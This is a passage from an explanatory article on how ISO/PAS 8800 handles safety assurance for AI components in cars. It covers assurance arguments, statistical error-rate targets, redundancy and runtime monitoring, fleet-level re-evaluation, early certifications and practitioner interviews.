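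ISO also changed how it specifies methods. Part 6 gives each method a degree of recommendation for each ASIL, while Clause 12, as Hawkins restates it, calls for "an appropriate combination" of the four ways to derive test cases. Developers choose the combination and must justify it.

### From tables to arguments

Clause 8 of ISO/PAS 8800 calls for an assurance argument specific to each project rather than setting detailed rules like the method tables. Its headings cover the argument's context, categories of evidence, the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and evaluation of the overall argument. Annex B adds a 14-page example structure.

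Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, show how developers build such an argument by asking what they want to claim, how they can prove it, what doubts remain and how the design addresses them. The claim might be that the pedestrian detector finds people against a low sun, and the evidence might be a test on 5,000 such images. If a reviewer doubts the result because all the images came from one camera, the team has to record more images or add another sensor. Joyce and colleagues, of the consultancy Critical Systems Labs, welcome ISO/PAS 8800 because it does more than patch AI into a conventional approach, and they recommend it as an interim solution for other industries, including aerospace.

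Arguments also discourage companies from treating ISO 26262 as a checklist rather than a framework for processes, a habit that HORIBA MIRA describes. But two companies can present quite different arguments for similar detectors, and assessors no longer have a common table for judging which is stronger.

ISO kept the method tables. Developers using ISO/PAS 8800 must still meet the requirements of ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and "classic systematic faults", so the tables still apply to the code that loads the images and runs the network. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates a battery's charge, begins by assigning the AI system and its models to ISO/PAS 8800 and the rest to ISO 26262. ISO 26262 itself provides a precedent, since it already excludes model-based development from some of its requirements, as Borg and colleagues pointed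 out in 2018.

UL 4600, UL's 2020 standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument that the product is safe, and leaves the engineering methods to the company. ISO took this approach four years later. Philip Koopman, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on the V model, was a principal author of the UL standard. UL 4600 covers the whole autonomous vehicle, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers only its AI elements and relies on other standards for the rest.

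### The general standards behind ISO 26262

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) address the same problem for all industries in the technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the German edition, the report is meant to make developers aware of the properties, risk factors, methods and constraints of AI. It contains no requirements. Its assessment of the methods in IEC 61508, the parent standard of ISO 26262, is the counterpart of Annex C for industry in general.

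The report classifies AI by usage level, which describes the task the AI performs, and by technology class, which reflects how complex the problem is and how far existing standards apply. Existing standards are enough for Class I. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 gives the example of AI technology for which ISO 26262 is sufficient. A small decision tree that reviewers can read like code might qualify for Class I, but the pedestrian detector would not. The classes therefore separate learned components that the 2017 count had grouped together. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts several ideas from the report but does not explicitly use its classes.

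A successor with requirements is being developed. The certification company Nemko describes the report as a foundation for a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Genorma's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, lists that part as "Requirements", registered in May 2024. Comments on a draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. O'Brien expects the next version of IEC 61508 to include the report's content as requirements.

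ISO received a similar proposal for cars, Part 2 of ISO/PAS 8800, on 3 March 2026. The Albanian standards body, DPS, lists it as in development and describes it as a foundation of general requirements, with more detailed requirements for methods such as machine learning in later parts. In a later entry, the Serbian standards institute lists 16 March as the project's end date.

### Intent, the decision to learn and interpretable models

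The requirements that Hawkins restates are the best public evidence of what happened to the other proposals. He notes that his example does not address every requirement, so if a proposal is missing from it, that does not prove that ISO rejected the idea.

| Early proposal | Nearest counterpart in ISO/PAS 8800 | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| State requirements by intent | "Sufficient measures", with an argument that they work (Clause 10) | Taken up |
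| Program wherever programming is enough | A justification that the chosen AI can meet its requirements (Clause 10) | Apparently dropped, without a stated rejection |
| Choose the most interpretable adequate model | The same justification | Apparently dropped, without a stated rejection |
| Adapt structural coverage to networks | Evidence that unintended functionality is absent (Clause 12) | Changed |
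| Keep learning to single components | Annex F; a scope open to all AI methods | The restriction contradicted, the milder advice uncertain |
| Set a limit on the error rate | Quantitative targets (Clause 8.6) and statistical tests (Clause 12) | Taken up |
| Require redundancy and monitors | Clauses 10 and 14, Annex G | Taken up |

Salay and colleagues wanted ISO to specify the purpose of a technique and how mature it must be. ISO adopted the first idea: developers must define sufficient measures to make the AI components meet their safety requirements, and must support the effectiveness of those measures with an argument. But ISO did not require the techniques to be "accepted", so developers rely on their own argument instead of a professional consensus, which was still lacking in 2018.

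The decision gate checked whether a programmed component could do the job. Clause 10 instead checks whether the selected AI technology can do it, so it assumes the team has already chosen AI. A team could satisfy this rule while using a neural network for a task that ten lines of code would handle. ISO may have left the choice to the vehicle-level work that precedes ISO/PAS 8800, where a check for programmed alternatives would make more sense, but no public passage shows that it did.

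British regulations define exactly what a stop sign looks like, but not how a dirty sign in fog appears to a camera, so the developers in Hawkins's stop-sign example would probably have passed the gate. The published example does not discuss this. The developers choose a widely used type of detection network because it has worked in automated driving before, and they start from the weights of a network built for a lorry to save training costs.

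Interpretability plays no part in this choice either. The team trains many candidates, keeps those that meet the performance and robustness requirements, and picks the one with the best balance between misses and false alarms. Under the 2018 proposal, the team would also have had to show that no easier-to-interpret type of model was good enough.

No heading in ISO/PAS 8800 mentions interpretability, although the text may discuss it, for example in Annex D on safety-related properties. Assessors have meanwhile begun to look for the factors that affect a model's performance, such as rain or road friction. O'Brien recommends analyses that reveal these factors and identify the data worth collecting next. An engineer can use these analyses to learn that a detector fails in rain without understanding how it recognises people. They are easier than interpreting the network, but they reveal only weaknesses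 related to factors that someone thought to record.

### Coverage, software units and end-to-end networks

ISO/PAS 8800 keeps one purpose of structural coverage, which is to expose functionality that no requirement calls for. Hawkins lists "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties" among the things that verification must support. The contents list has no heading for coverage, and a neuron-based measure would fit poorly because, according to ISO's abstract, the document does not focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. The omission was probably wise, given the disappointing experiments with neuron coverage. Hawkins uses a method that gives both test results and formal proofs of robustness to disturbances such as haze, which is closer to Cheng and colleagues' proposal than to counting neurons.

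Annex F, "Identification of software units within NN-based systems", addresses a question that the Swedish workshops had raised and Salay and colleagues had answered by assumption. At three pages, it is unlikely to give a full method. Its title implies that such systems contain software units, but not whether a unit is a whole network or part of one. If a group of layers could count as a unit, the 2017 objection would apply again, because retraining may change what those layers do.

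ISO states in the introduction that the document "is not restricted to specific AI methods or specific vehicle functions", so an end-to-end steering network falls within its scope. This contradicts the stricter version of the 2017 advice, that ISO should allow learning only in individual components. The milder version, that ISO should not encourage end-to-end learning, is compatible with the public text.

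Some of the restated requirements suit modular designs better. Developers must test separately any AI components that can be tested alone, then integrate them step by step. With a pedestrian detector, a lane finder and a path planner, they get three sets of results before testing the whole system. An end-to-end network is a single component, so testing it meets both requirements but provides no intermediate evidence.

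Large language models add to the problem. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines their use in vehicles and finds only a few short sections in ISO/PAS 8800 on value alignment, meaning whether a model acts on the values people intend. It also builds a safety argument for the hazard of delayed steering caused by a slow model, and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. Part of the assurance now depends on the company that trained the model, which is outside the carmaker's development process.

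### Error rates as requirements

Participants in the Swedish workshops had also asked whether a misclassification could be treated like a hardware failure, for which ISO 26262 sets target rates. O'Brien describes a consensus in functional safety that hardware is analysed quantitatively and software qualitatively. Learned components now fall between the two. According to a note in Clause 12 that she quotes, the analysis of requirements for machine learning "relies on statistical tests". Missing one pedestrian in a test set is therefore no longer a violation in itself if the rate of misses stays within the target. ISO still requires pass and fail criteria for each test case, but a team can reconcile this with a target rate by treating a whole set of images as one case.

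ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that the acceptable risk for the vehicle already exists as error rates for the AI component, but ISO does not supply those rates. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) identifies this as a weakness. According to the paper, no such rates exist for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves under limited conditions while the driver stays ready to take over.

To convert a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles into a rate per frame, engineers have to know how the misses cluster. In Hawkins's stop-sign example, the detector must recognise a sign in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, the car records about 170 such frames for each sign. If the misses are scattered at random, the detector will report every sign many times. But if they are concentrated on dirty signs, it can miss one sign in 20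 in every frame and still meet the requirement.

A failure rate measured on one set of roads may also be wrong for another where rain or fog is more common. O'Brien's method measures the failure rate in each such context and weights it by how likely that context is in the new operating domain. The prediction holds only if each context affects the detector equally in both places and the list of contexts includes everything that matters.

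### Redundancy and monitoring

Salay and colleagues wanted ISO to require fault tolerance because they doubted that training could make error rates low enough. ISO now requires it in Clause 10, under which developers must define measures to reduce the risk from the errors an AI component still makes, as well as measures that help it meet its requirements. Annex G, on architectural and development measures, is the longest annex in the document at 15 pages. ISO says it adapted its redundancy patterns from TR 5469, so their resemblance to the Canadian patterns does not show a direct influence.

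In Hawkins's example, the vehicle has several parallel channels of information, and a step before the network may reject images that are too dark, too noisy or from a damaged camera. A rejection can trigger a safe state. Programmers can write this check with fixed thresholds, so the method tables of Part 6 apply to it in full. The check does not detect when a clear image shows something unfamiliar, which is the harder problem that out-of-distribution monitors are meant to solve.

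*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes FAME, a monitor that checks a learned component against formal specifications while the system runs. The paper presents FAME as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262 and as support for the operational monitoring requirements of ISO/PAS 8800, because every alarm can be traced through a specification to a safety goal. The monitor is a practical form of the partial specification of 2018. The claim of compliance comes from the paper itself, not from an independent assessor.

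Clause 14 extends monitoring from individual cars to the fleet. According to O'Brien, companies must have a process to assure AI safety in operation, evaluate safety-related events in the field and take countermeasures where necessary. The clause's headings also include periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, and retraining followed by renewed validation and approval. The early clause-by-clause assessments paid much less attention to what happens after release.

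### Applying ISO/PAS 8800 in 2025 and 2026

SGS-TÜV Saar certified the AI safety processes of the Chinese carmaker Geely within a year of ISO/PAS 8800's publication (Automotive World, *Geely Auto awarded first global ISO/PAS 8800:2024 AI safety certification*; Awan, 2025, *First global ISO/PAS 8800:2024 AI safety certification awarded to Geely*, 7 August 2025). A year later, TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its own first certificate, for the management processes of the research centre of the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng. These certificates cover how a company works and don't measure how often a particular detector fails to detect a person. Cox (2026), in *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems*, reports a first product certificate, for the chip-design company Synopsys.

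Assessors do not find the document easy to apply. O'Brien calls it open-ended, which leaves companies free to develop their own techniques, but she adds that the industry has not agreed on how to demonstrate an acceptable level of AI risk. TÜV Rheinland warns that the requirements "are not always clearly defined", though it sells training and audits to help companies meet them.

Interviews with practitioners suggest less progress than the certificates do. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026), a master's thesis written with IBM, draws on interviews with 18 people in the field. Some knew the document, but the thesis found hardly any formal frameworks for conforming to it in their organisations. Conformity is voluntary, and a company that meets all 49 binding requirements now may have to repeat the work when ISO revises them.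 Eleven of the 18 worked in Sweden and none in China, where the two certified carmakers are based, so the findings may not hold for the whole industry.

An argument-based document does not resolve all of the interviewees' complaints about the older standards. One interviewee called a failure mode and effects analysis of software architecture senseless because software can fail in millions of ways, yet O'Brien lists the technique among those proposed in Clause 13 for AI systems. The same interviewee said nobody can produce a safety case for each of thousands of software updates. Joyce and colleagues expect AI to shorten the interval between updates from years to months or even weeks, so developers will have to keep an assurance argument valid through far more changes.

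Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld suggest making conformity part of each development cycle, with checkpoints and AI tools that do some of the documentation. In a second round of interviews, six practitioners were open to such tools but wanted people to remain in charge and accountable. Of the five clauses they considered, they saw the least scope for automation in Clause 9, where developers turn a goal such as not hitting pedestrians into testable requirements.
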